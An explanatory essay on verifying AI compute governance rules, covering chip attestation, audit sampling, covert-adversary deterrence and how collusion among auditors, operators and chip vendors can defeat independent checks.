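# Verifying compute rules when auditors, operators and chip vendors may collude

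## Compute rules and the parties that have to be believed

Compute rules are laws, licence terms or treaty provisions that govern who may own AI chips, where the chips may be located and what they may be used for. "Compute" means computing power. AI systems run on specialised processors, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install in data centres by the thousand and connect into clusters. Companies use these clusters for training and inference. Training builds a model by passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Inference is running the finished model, for example when a chatbot answers a question.

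Regulators look to chips because chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that compute is a physical asset, unlike data and algorithms, and that nobody can develop or run an AI system without it. But most checks on compute rules depend on at least one party telling the truth, whether a chip company about its product, an inspector about a visit or a data centre about its customers. Those parties may own one another, pay one another or answer to the same government, so checks that look separate can fail together.

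### Three rules

A training limit forbids anyone to build a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), leaves the number open as "fewer than X". A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but only required developers to report training runs above it (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, 2025). Whoever checks compliance with a ban or a reporting duty must find out how much computing went into a model.

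An export condition restricts where chips may go and who may use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued a broad one in November 2026. Its stated aim is to stop buyers from getting round existing limits by renting chips remotely in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will serve such a customer. To show that it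 did not know, it must keep records of the data centre's customer checks, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS therefore relies on what the customer disclosed, what the data centre recorded and what the exporter kept.

The third rule requires developers to test a model before deployment. Baker and colleagues give the example of a test of how far a new model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the test shows an unmanageable risk, the developer must reduce the risk and test again before releasing the model at scale. Whoever checks this rule has to know that the developer ran the test honestly and that the released model is the one tested.

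### Four roles

Each of these checks involves four parties. The operator, whose compliance is in question, runs the data centre. The vendor designs or sells the chips or servers and usually controls their cryptographic keys and firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. The auditor carries out the checks and reports on them. The verifier is the party that must be convinced, such as a regulator, another state or the public.

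Baker and colleagues use two roles from computer security, a Prover and a Verifier. The Prover may be a company or a whole government, and the Verifier both gathers the evidence and judges it. Combining those two jobs is a sensible simplification as long as the auditor is honest. If the auditor might lie, whoever judges the evidence is relying on a report about a building they have never entered, so the two jobs need separate names.

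One company can also hold two of the roles. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia, the dominant vendor, announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to verify where its chips are (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). The providers must install Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence software, and Nvidia will inspect sites itself after delivery (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). The software covers a little over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, whereas Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million in 2023 alone.

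Congress may make the arrangement compulsory. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government when they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia would thus report on its own customers. It has a commercial reason to go easy on good customers and a legal reason to keep the government satisfied, and a regulator that relies on its data has to guess which motive is stronger.

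### The technical vocabulary

Proposals for checking compute rules use four terms again and again.

Attestation is a chip's signed statement about its own identity, software or settings. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* gives the example of a GPU that returns a signed record showing that it is a genuine Nvidia part with the latest security update.

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor. The machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change what runs inside it, and the processor can attest to which code is running there. Vendors sell the feature as Confidential Computing. For example, an auditor can run a secret test on a company's secret model inside the sealed part, and only "pass" or "fail" comes out. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted such confidential safety evaluations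 with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software.

A commitment is a short digest, or hash, that fixes some data without revealing it. For example, an operator files the hash of a half-trained model in March and hands over the weights in June. If it has changed even one number since March, the hashes will not match. The hash alone only detects later changes, so an operator that commits to a false record in March can hand over the same false record in June and the hashes will match. Reuel and colleagues describe a scheme in which the operator saves hashed snapshots throughout training, and a neutral cluster later checks that the declared training steps lead from each snapshot to the next.

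A root of trust is the component or key that a check relies on without further proof. For example, people accept a signature from an Nvidia GPU because Nvidia certified the private key inside. Attestation and trusted execution environments both depend on a root of trust, and therefore on whoever made it.

### One claim, from the chip to the verifier

An operator might declare that its cluster ran only permitted work. Nvidia has published enough about its system to show how far existing tools can support such a claim and which parties handle it along the way.

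First, the chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the measurements. In the documentation for one of its switch systems, NVIDIA describes a private key that only the signing component can access, with a certificate chain that ends at NVIDIA's own certificate authority. The vendor writes the firmware and issues the certificates, so a dishonest vendor could falsify the measurements before anyone else handles them.

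The record then passes through the operator's servers, where, according to NVIDIA, an agent program collects the measurements and sends them out over a secure channel. Editing a signed record breaks the signature, but the operator has easier options, such as leaving the agent off some of its servers. The GPU also shares the machine with a central processor, often from another company. In Intel's documented design, a trusted execution environment on the Intel processor supplies the measurements that establish trust in the GPU, so a second vendor has to be believed.

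Next, somebody must compare the measurements with known good values, which Nvidia also publishes. A page on the wiki of the IETF, the internet standards body, describes a public Nvidia service with entries for graphics drivers, network-card firmware and switch software. A remote Nvidia service makes the comparison. Nvidia defines attestation as giving "independent confirmation" that systems are authentic and unmodified. The confirmation is independent of the operator but hardly of Nvidia, which supplied the certificate, the reference values and the verdict.

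At this point the verifier can learn that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but it still needs a record of the chip's jobs to learn what work the chip did. Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign a certificate for each job, stating for instance that a given model came from given code and data, and they note that a limited version already exists as open-source software. The "only" in the claim is hard to establish, because certificates for permitted jobs are no evidence about a job whose certificate the operator deleted. To address this, they propose permanent secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, so that the software can prevent certificates from being skipped or discarded. In typical designs the vendor approves the software, although Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to give the verifier that power.

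The auditor comes last and checks the certificates against the operator's declaration and the racks in the building. It can miss a rack by mistake or through collusion. Even an honest auditor can arrive too late. The committee text of the Chip Security Act lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one acceptable mechanism, but Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator with notice of a visit can move incriminating equipment out first.

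The verifier receives a report from the auditor. If the auditor includes the raw signatures, the verifier can recheck them, but it has no comparable way to confirm that the auditor entered every room.

### What a full check has to cover

Baker and colleagues break the problem into four subgoals. Their scope is large-scale use, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The verifier must establish that:

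1. declared work is described accurately, so that the operator really did the training or inference it reports;
2. declared work complies with the rule, since an operator may report a forbidden job truthfully and hope that nobody notices;
3. known clusters did nothing else besides the declared work;
4. no unknown clusters exist that could do forbidden work out of sight.

If all four hold, the only large-scale violation that can have taken place is one made up of small violations in several categories. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds lower to account for this.

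Under this scheme, a rational cheater picks the subgoal where discovery is least likely, so the chance of catching the cheater is roughly the lowest of the four, not the average. If three subgoals have a 90 per cent chance of detection and the fourth has a 20 per cent chance, the scheme catches about one such cheater in five.

The three example rules depend on different subgoals in the list. A training limit needs all of them, because a developer could do the excess training under a false description, in the idle hours of a declared cluster, or in a building that nobody knows about. The export condition depends heavily on the fourth subgoal, and its remote-access part also requires knowing who is using the declared clusters. The test before deployment needs the first subgoal as well as the second, because even a perfect test is useless if it is run on the wrong model.

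Baker and colleagues assemble six layers of verification to meet the four subgoals. Each layer is a family of similar methods that covers all four, so in principle one complete layer would be enough and the rest would be backups.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main doubt, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip's own signed records | Untrusted suppliers, unsolved technical problems |
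| Network taps | Copies of the traffic between chips | Technical, logistical and security problems |
| Analogue sensors | Power draw and similar readings, plus re-runs of samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and a probable need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | The number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews | Staff who answer questions | Accomplices who can lie undetected |
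| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Third parties find it hard to verify |

The personnel layers are closest to ready, since a whistleblower needs no new hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip and device layers until much more research and engineering is done. They are still encouraged overall, because the six layers are "largely independent" and a gap in one doesn't disable the others.

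That independence applies mostly to the methods. A flaw in a power sensor doesn't affect a whistleblower hotline, but the people behind the two may not be independent of each other. Baker and colleagues set aside the question of which organisations should carry out the checks, although they count untrusted suppliers and operators among the threats to chip security. A single government might license the vendor, own the operator, appoint the auditor and have the power to jail the whistleblower. The verifier would still count six layers, but it is unclear how many would give it evidence if the operator, vendor and auditor had agreed on the answer beforehand.

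## The independent cheater that most proposals assume

Most proposals for checking compute rules assume an easier case than collusion, in which the operator breaks the rule alone for commercial gain and the auditor and chip vendor stay honest. Such an independent cheater might be a cloud company that trains a model above the legal limit because it expects the model to earn more than the fine. It can lie in its declarations and delete records, but it can't forge a chip's signature or learn in advance which records the auditor will request.

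Even assuming that a developer might cheat on its own goes further than most current law. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US executive order and the UK's voluntary model tests, and concludes that all three rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None came with an independent technical way to check those figures.

### Catching a large training run

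*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and detailed scheme for catching an operator that lies. The title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The scheme was meant to give governments high confidence that nobody was using large numbers of specialised chips for a forbidden training run, without restricting consumer devices or exposing companies' models and data.

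Each chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The operator keeps enough information about every training run to prove which run produced the weights in each snapshot. If an inspector finds a snapshot that the operator can't trace to a permitted run, the operator has probably broken the rule. Governments also track chips through the supply chain and keep a directory of their owners, so that nobody can build a large untracked stock.

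Inspectors need to examine only a random sample of chips from the directory, because a large run occupies thousands of chips, any of which may hold an incriminating snapshot.

Shavit meant the scheme for governments that regulate domestic companies and for countries that check one another. In both cases, the operator is assumed to cheat only if it expects to avoid detection. The scheme also needs an honest chipmaker. Shavit concedes that it is vulnerable if the chipmaker colludes with the operator or if several operators pool their chips. The chipmaker's firmware takes the snapshots, so a colluding chipmaker could prevent it from taking an incriminating one.

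### How many samples an auditor needs

Suppose that a share p of an operator's records is false and that an auditor picks k records at random. Each pick misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and all k picks miss them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a system that stores hashes of all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. A data centre that handles a billion requests needs no more challenges than one that handles ten million, as long as the false share is the same.

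A violation of fixed size, though, takes up a smaller share of the chips as the total grows. If that share is p, an auditor who wants 95 per cent confidence of detecting the violation needs roughly 3/p random samples. A forbidden run on 1,000 chips takes up 1 per cent of a fleet of 100,000, so about 300 inspections are enough. In a national stock of four million chips, the same run takes up 0.025 per cent, and the auditor needs about 12,000 inspections. Shavit's scheme may require even more, because inspecting a chip from the forbidden run reveals the violation only if the chip saved a snapshot during that run.

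### When cheating stops paying

A regulator may not need 95 per cent confidence. Let d be the probability of detection, F the penalty and G the gain from cheating. An operator that weighs profit against fines will lose money on average by cheating if:

d × F > G

If cheating gains the operator 100 million dollars and the penalty is 1 billion, the operator breaks even when the probability of detection is 10 per cent and loses money on average when it is higher. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, an auditor needs 106 samples to exceed that probability, about a thirtieth of the 3,200 needed for near-certain detection. The smaller sample will be very attractive to a regulator with few inspectors.

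The inequality applies when the cheater keeps the gain even after detection. If the regulator can confiscate the gain, the operator profits only when it escapes detection, and the break-even probability falls to G/(G + F), or about 9 per cent in the example. Confiscation matters more when fines are low. With a fine of only 100 million dollars, an operator that keeps its gain has no financial reason to stop unless detection is certain. Confiscation lowers the break-even probability to 50 per cent. For a training limit, confiscation would mean deleting the model, which is hard to enforce because anyone with access to the weights can copy them.

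### The covert adversary

Cryptographers have a formal version of this cheater, called a covert adversary. The term comes from the first version (2007) of Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010). The paper is about secure multiparty computation, a family of methods that let parties who distrust one another compute a joint result without revealing their inputs, as in an electronic auction with secret bids.

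Designers of such methods usually assumed one of two opponents. A semi-honest party follows the procedure but tries to learn extra information from the messages it receives. A malicious party may do anything. A covert adversary may also do anything, but it wants to avoid getting caught. Aumann and Lindell think the covert model describes many business, financial, political and diplomatic settings, where honesty is too much to expect but exposure would be damaging.

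Their definition uses a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a strategy would succeed in cheating with some probability, the honest parties must catch the cheater with at least ε times that probability. The definition multiplies the two because some adversaries cheat only occasionally. A party that cheats in 1 per cent of runs behaves honestly in the other 99 per cent, so no procedure could catch it in half of all runs. The guarantee doesn't prevent cheating, and a covert adversary that risks being caught may succeed.

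In return, the defence needs far fewer resources. In Aumann and Lindell's procedure for two parties, one party prepares several encrypted copies of the computation. The other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check them, and uses the remaining copy. If one of ten copies is corrupt, the cheater escapes only when that copy is the one left closed. Together with some protection for the inputs, three copies give a deterrence factor of one half and ten give about nine tenths. A rival procedure against malicious parties needed a comparable security setting of at least 680, which researchers hoped to cut to 160, and the amount of data exchanged grew with that setting. Those figures date from 2010, but Nargis and Hasan, in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model* (2024), still describe protocols for covert adversaries as significantly more efficient.

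The saving arises because a covert adversary has to stay hidden every time it cheats, whereas an openly hostile attacker loses nothing when an attempt fails and can try again, so the defender has to block every attempt. If an operator cheats once a month with a 10 per cent chance of being caught each time, it has only a 28 per cent chance of getting through a year undetected.

In a related argument, Ansari says governance hardware should be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a visible trace, because making it completely tamper-proof is unrealistic. However, a visible trace deters only parties that care whether their interference is discovered.

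Detection also has to lead to a penalty. In the basic covert model, an honest party that catches a cheat has no way to prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) adds a certificate that the honest party can publish without revealing its own data and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. Asharov and Orlandi expect even a small deterrence factor to discourage cheating when exposure can bring public humiliation or legal consequences. For compute rules, a chip's signed record that contradicts the operator's signed declaration could serve a similar purpose.

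In the two-party cryptographic procedure, the party that opens the copies is also the party that wants to know the truth. That is no longer the case when a verifier sends an auditor to open them. Aumann and Lindell's guarantee is only that honest parties will detect the cheating, so if the auditor is dishonest, the verifier may never hear of it. An auditor who holds a certificate proving the cheating can also decline to publish it.

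### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US rule on data centres that rent chips to Chinese and other restricted companies is based on a similar assumption about the cheater. It applies once a data centre gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

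The rule leaves most of the checking to companies, since exporters depend on the data centre's know-your-customer checks. An exporter can't protect itself by not asking about those checks. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information about them, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). National Law Review describes the consequence more mildly, as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before proceeding.

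BIS also anticipated several ways round the threshold. Data centres that operate as a single pooled resource count together. The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country who is training models for a Chinese company. A data centre that begins to serve restricted companies after its chips arrive needs authorisation, and one that already served them has 90 days to get a licence.

A customer could still split its order, renting 700 chips from each of ten unrelated providers to stay below the threshold at every one. If it trained a single model across all ten, the sites might count as linked, but no provider could easily notice. Ansari identifies this as the main difficulty with know-your-customer rules, which are simple for one provider to apply but hard to coordinate among many.

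The design is reasonable against an independent cheater. A tenant that lies about its owners has to fool a data centre that wants to keep its chip supply, and the exporter has its own reasons to read the data centre's file carefully. But the exporter sees only what the data centre sends. If the data centre wants the tenant's business badly enough to help with the lie, the exporter receives a convincing file and can ship the chips in good faith.

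A separate US rule of January 2026 relies even more on trust in the buyer. The rule, published in the Federal Register, sets conditions for certain chip exports to China. One is that the final recipient will use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access, so the recipient would screen its own users on behalf of a foreign government.

### Whether a state fits the model

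The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions or trade blacklisting. Such threats are based on the assumption that penalties can deter a government.

That view is reasonable, because a government that secretly breaks a treaty limit on training has strong reasons to hide it. Exposure could bring sanctions and would free its rivals to break the limit too. In this respect, such a government closely resembles Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary.

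The gain and the penalty are harder to fit to a government than to a company. A company's gain depends on what customers will pay. A government might value a lead in military AI at 20 billion dollars, or refuse to put a price on it. If the penalty were 1 billion dollars, deterring a government that expects to gain 20 billion would require a detection probability of 2,000 per cent, so extra inspections can't deter the violation. The penalty would have to rise, but no court can reliably collect a fine from a major power. A state instead risks the reaction of other states, which may hold back if sanctions would hurt their own companies.

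A state may also need secrecy for only a few months. If each monthly inspection has a 10 per cent chance of finding a forbidden run, a six-month run has a 53 per cent chance of going undetected. Discovery in the seventh month may bring a penalty, but the state already has the model. Aumann and Lindell compare this kind of situation to a bank robbery in which the robber may keep the money after arrest. The strictest version of their definition prevents this by requiring that a cheater who is caught learns nothing, which an inspector who arrives after training has finished cannot guarantee.

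The covert model therefore fits a state that values the agreement's survival more than one extra AI model. It fits poorly if the state expects the agreement to collapse anyway, or believes the AI model will protect it from retaliation.

A covert adversary fears exposure, but it may still have help, in which case it is not independent. A government, for example, can fear exposure as much as any company does and still control the auditor and the vendor. The deterrence inequality still applies to such a coalition, but its probability of detection may be close to zero.

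### What the formulas take for granted

The calculations above depend on four premises.

For sampling to be honest, the auditor must pick records at random and the operator must not learn the picks early. An auditor who colludes with the operator can choose clean records or warn the operator which records will be examined. None of the examined records is then false, so the probability of detection is zero however many are sampled. An auditor whose income depends on the operator may have a motive to do this even without an explicit agreement.

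The auditor's instruments must also reveal that a false record is false. If they do so only with probability r, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − pr)ᵏ. An ordinary defect is tolerable, since an instrument that misses half of all violations roughly doubles the number of samples needed. But if a vendor makes its chips sign false statements for a favoured operator, r falls to zero and taking more samples does not help. Location checks on chips depend on the vendor's honesty in the same way.

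Sampling depends on a complete list of chips, because the verifier can sample only the chips and records it knows about. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover undeclared compute, so their 96 per cent figure applies only to traffic from a monitored data centre. A lone operator may hide a few machines, but hiding thousands is much easier with a seller who falsifies delivery records or a government that protects the site.

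The penalty must be enforceable. A company with assets of $50 million can't pay a fine of $1 billion, so a shell company can break the inequality without an accomplice. Collusion with the state weakens the penalty further, because if the government that would collect the fine also owns the operator, the fine only moves money from one public account to another.

A government is the most dangerous ally a cheater can have because it can make all four premises false at once. It can appoint the auditor, give orders to a domestic vendor, keep a data centre off the list and decline to prosecute.

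### Where the simpler model is enough

Many compute rules will apply to companies in countries with working courts. If inspectors are paid from public funds and the chip vendor has no stake in the operator, a regulator can reasonably plan for an operator that cheats without help from either.

Planning for a stronger opponent would also delay enforcement. Ansari rates cloud billing records and coarse power monitoring as deployable now, and know-your-customer checks as a near-term option. On-chip metering, which would count the operations a chip performs, still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would take another four years to become widespread enough to matter. A regulator that waited for them might go most of a decade without checking compliance with a domestic training limit.

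As a compromise, Ansari suggests that regulators could adapt the performance counters in current Nvidia chips, which engineers use for debugging, for domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate. The counters are weak against a determined opponent because firmware can access them. For higher assurance, Ansari favours a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. Nobody has yet measured how much this would reduce performance.

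The independent-cheater model is sound only while auditors, operators and chip vendors remain separate. If a vendor buys a share in a cloud company, the chips return the same signed records as before, but the vendor now profits when its customer cheats. A regulator that relies on this model has to track who owns and pays whom, as well as which chips are running.

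## What collusion is and what it changes

Collusion over a compute rule is a secret agreement between at least two of the operator, the vendor and the auditor to deceive the verifier. For example, an operator trains a model with more compute than the law allows and pays the auditor to leave one hall of the data centre out of the report. Both choose to take part, and the plan fails if either refuses.

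Designers of checks know that parties may collude, but usually assume that collusion is limited. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that a trusted execution environment protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for checking AI outputs that allows for colluding checkers as long as they hold only a minority of the votes. Such assumptions make the design problem manageable, but whether they hold for a particular data centre depends on who owns, pays and commands the parties. They can also fail without an explicit agreement.

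### Collusion and its relatives

Under common ownership, one company holds several roles, so collusion requires no agreement between separate parties. Google designs AI chips, runs them in its own data centres and trains its Gemini models on them. Huawei does the same in China with its Ascend chips and Pangu models. Baker and colleagues list both among the chip designers that have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. If a regulator asked either company for a chip-signed record of a training run, the evidence would come from a chip designed by the company being checked.

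One company can hold several roles even in a carefully designed test. Trask and colleagues tested a Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on secret questions from outside evaluators. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report, but Intel and Nvidia supplied the protected processors. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement requires more trust in Google. They also couldn't open all the code to inspection, which AVERI, a research institute and one of the evaluators, knew and accepted. There is no sign that Google cheated, but the evaluators had fewer independent parties to rely on than the list of participants suggests.

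State compulsion means that a government orders a party to take part, and that party may not be free to refuse or to talk about the order. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an earlier government attempt to shape hardware, the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in backdoor. Government agencies could use the backdoor to listen to voice messages once they had established their authority to do so. A secret order to an AI chip vendor would be harder to deal with than the Clipper chip, which was public. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), nothing in the design of attestation stops a spy agency and a manufacturer from jointly producing valid attestations for a fake machine. This wouldn't necessarily let them read the data inside a genuine machine that is already running, but it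 is enough to get around a training limit, because the fake machine can report permitted work while the real chips do something else.

In infiltration, an attacker uses a party's product or staff without that party's knowledge. Ansari considers this the most serious threat from states. An agent at the design, packaging or manufacturing stage could insert a backdoor into an entire production run. The vendor would then sell compromised chips in good faith, so interviewing it would not reveal the backdoor.

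Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain so much influence over the regulator responsible for verification that it no longer wants to find violations. The regulator might raise the training threshold above every model the companies plan to build, or cut the inspection budget. Audits may then achieve nothing, even if every one is honest. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint as they grow more powerful, and mentions one that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics.

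Shared error involves no dishonest checker. Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can attack its protected memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that Intel and AMD both exclude such attacks from what their products are meant to resist. A dishonest operator could exploit this gap in both makes of processor, so a verifier that demands attestations from each may not get two independent checks.

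The differences affect what a regulator can do. Offering leniency to the first party that confesses may end a bargain between two companies. The offer can't work that way within a single company, and a vendor under a secret state order might face prison for accepting it. A vendor infiltrated by spies would willingly cooperate if it knew about them. Shared error calls for better engineering, and capture calls for a political remedy.

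Collusion, common ownership, state compulsion and infiltration all produce a coalition, meaning a set of parties whose combined actions deceive the verifier. What the coalition can do depends mainly on which roles it includes.

### What each coalition can hide

| Coalition | Can suppress | Can forge | Can forewarn of | Can keep off the books | Who is left to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor and operator | Failed tests, records that don't match | Site reports, meter readings | Visit dates, choice of samples | Halls and racks that the auditor skips | The vendor, from sales and repair records |
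| Operator and vendor | Log entries, firmware alarms | Chip identities, locations, job records | Remote checks, firmware updates | Chips missing from the vendor's sales records | An auditor who counts racks and measures power |
| Auditor and vendor | Chip flaws, suspicious orders | Evidence for or against the operator | Inspections of the vendor's other customers | Sales to third parties | The operator, from its own logs |
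| All three | Any finding at a known site | A full set of matching records | Every planned check | Entire data centres | Staff, power companies, chip factories, foreign intelligence |

An auditor and an operator need no technical skill to deceive a verifier, so theirs is probably the easiest coalition to form. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines whether a verifier can infer hidden computing from a data centre's electricity use when the operator controls the workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states. The analysis assumes that nobody can forge the meter reading and that the declared computation ran. If the verifier sends an auditor to read the meter and check the declared run, a corrupt auditor can make both assumptions false.

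The auditor can also accept a plausible excuse for a gap between the computation an operator declares and what its chips performed. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that an operator declares as 10²⁵ operations although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A complicit auditor could attribute the difference to repeated operations even if the run repeated nothing, which would let the operator use a third of the cluster's work for something else.

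An operator and a vendor who collude can corrupt the evidence at its source. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by the strongest opponent it can withstand. Commitments held by an outside witness expose later rewriting, and attested execution also stops the company that hosts the system from inventing records before they are committed. No grade withstands a compromised root of trust, which the colluding vendor controls.

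Rezabek and colleagues propose adding the cloud provider as a second root of trust, since it would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own machines. That is a reasonable assumption for a bank that rents servers. Under a compute rule, however, the cloud provider is often the operator whose compliance is in question, so its signature adds nothing against a coalition that includes it. An honest auditor still has cruder evidence, because they can see a chip in the rack even if the vendor falsifies its location.

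The coalition of auditor and vendor is unusual because the operator may know nothing about it. The two could hide a valued customer's violation without being asked. They could also invent a violation, perhaps to damage a cloud company that competes with one of the vendor's partners. An honest operator has its own logs and a strong incentive to produce them, so the verifier should give operators a way to contest a finding without going through the auditor.

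When the auditor, operator and chip vendor all collude, they can make the declaration, the chip records and the site report agree, which a verifier would normally find reassuring. Evidence of cheating then has to come from outside, for example from a power company whose bills don't fit the declared number of chips. Cankaya and colleagues avoid processors that both sides must trust, which reduces the vendor's influence, but somebody still has to confirm that the network taps cover every cable.

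### The arithmetic of common control

If three checks each catch 90 per cent of violations and fail independently, all three miss a violation with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that one coalition controls all three. In that case they miss everything. In the other 95 per cent of cases they work as before, so the overall miss rate is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1 per cent

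The small chance of common control has made the miss rate about 50 times as high. The verifier might respond in several ways:

| Change | Violations missed |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Add a fourth 90% check under the same control | 5.0% |
| Raise all three checks from 90% to 99% | 5.0% |
| Cut the chance of common control from 5% to 2% | 2.1% |
| Add a 50% check outside the coalition's reach | 2.5% |

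The outside check is much worse than the others at finding violations, yet it halves the number that escape because it still works when the others fail together. Even an outside check that catches only 2 per cent of violations would reduce that number slightly more than the fourth 90 per cent check would.

In general, if c is the chance of common control and each of n checks misses a share m of violations when it is honest, the miss rate is:

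c + (1 − c)mⁿ

Adding checks shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change c. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula of the same form for AI systems that audit other AI systems. They take it from engineers' work on machines whose backup parts fail for a common reason. In their example, a system and its auditor each miss 10 per cent of faults. If the two share no components, about 1 per cent of faults are missed by both. If shared components make every auditor of one type miss the same faults, and these are more than 1 per cent of all faults, a single auditor of a different type is better than any number of that type.

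Nobody has measured c, the chance of common control, for compute rules, and 5 per cent is only an illustration. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance would double the combined miss rate of three checks that each catch 90 per cent of violations.

The figure also has to describe violations rather than operators, because operators that control their checks have more reason to cheat. In a group of 1,000 operators, 50 might control all their checks. If a tenth of those 50 cheat and only a hundredth of the other 950 do, coalitions will commit 5 violations on average and independent cheaters will commit 9.5. Coalitions then make up 5 per cent of operators but commit 34 per cent of violations, and the three checks miss about 35 per cent of all violations.

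### Why more audits need not give more assurance

Regulators often respond to doubt by ordering another audit. The reasoning behind this can be set out in four premises:

1. Each audit has a good chance of detecting a violation.
2. A violation escapes only if every audit misses it or keeps quiet about it.
3. Whether one audit fails has no bearing on whether the next one does.
4. If so, each extra audit multiplies the chance of escape by a number well below one.

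It follows that enough audits can make the chance of escape as small as the regulator likes.

The detection premise may be true of each audit separately, and the premise about escape holds as long as a single alarm reaches the verifier. The multiplication is valid if the audits are also independent. Without independence, the other premises guarantee only that a group of audits is at least as good as its best member. Three 90 per cent audits might therefore miss anything from no violations, if their blind spots never overlap, to 10 per cent of violations, if their blind spots are identical.

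Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about AI safety techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, that happens 10 per cent of the time. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different circumstances to a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest.

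Checks may not be independent even when nobody is cheating. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment in which 27 programs, written separately to one specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. They also report that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was worth only about two independent votes. Neither result concerns compute audits, but both show that separate authorship and different brand names are weak evidence that checks will fail independently.

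False independence is also hard to detect from the results. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of combined AI systems, warns that a calculation that assumes independence produces a reassuring number with no sign that the assumption is wrong. Ten clean reports from ten auditors look the same whether the auditors are independent or all work for one owner.

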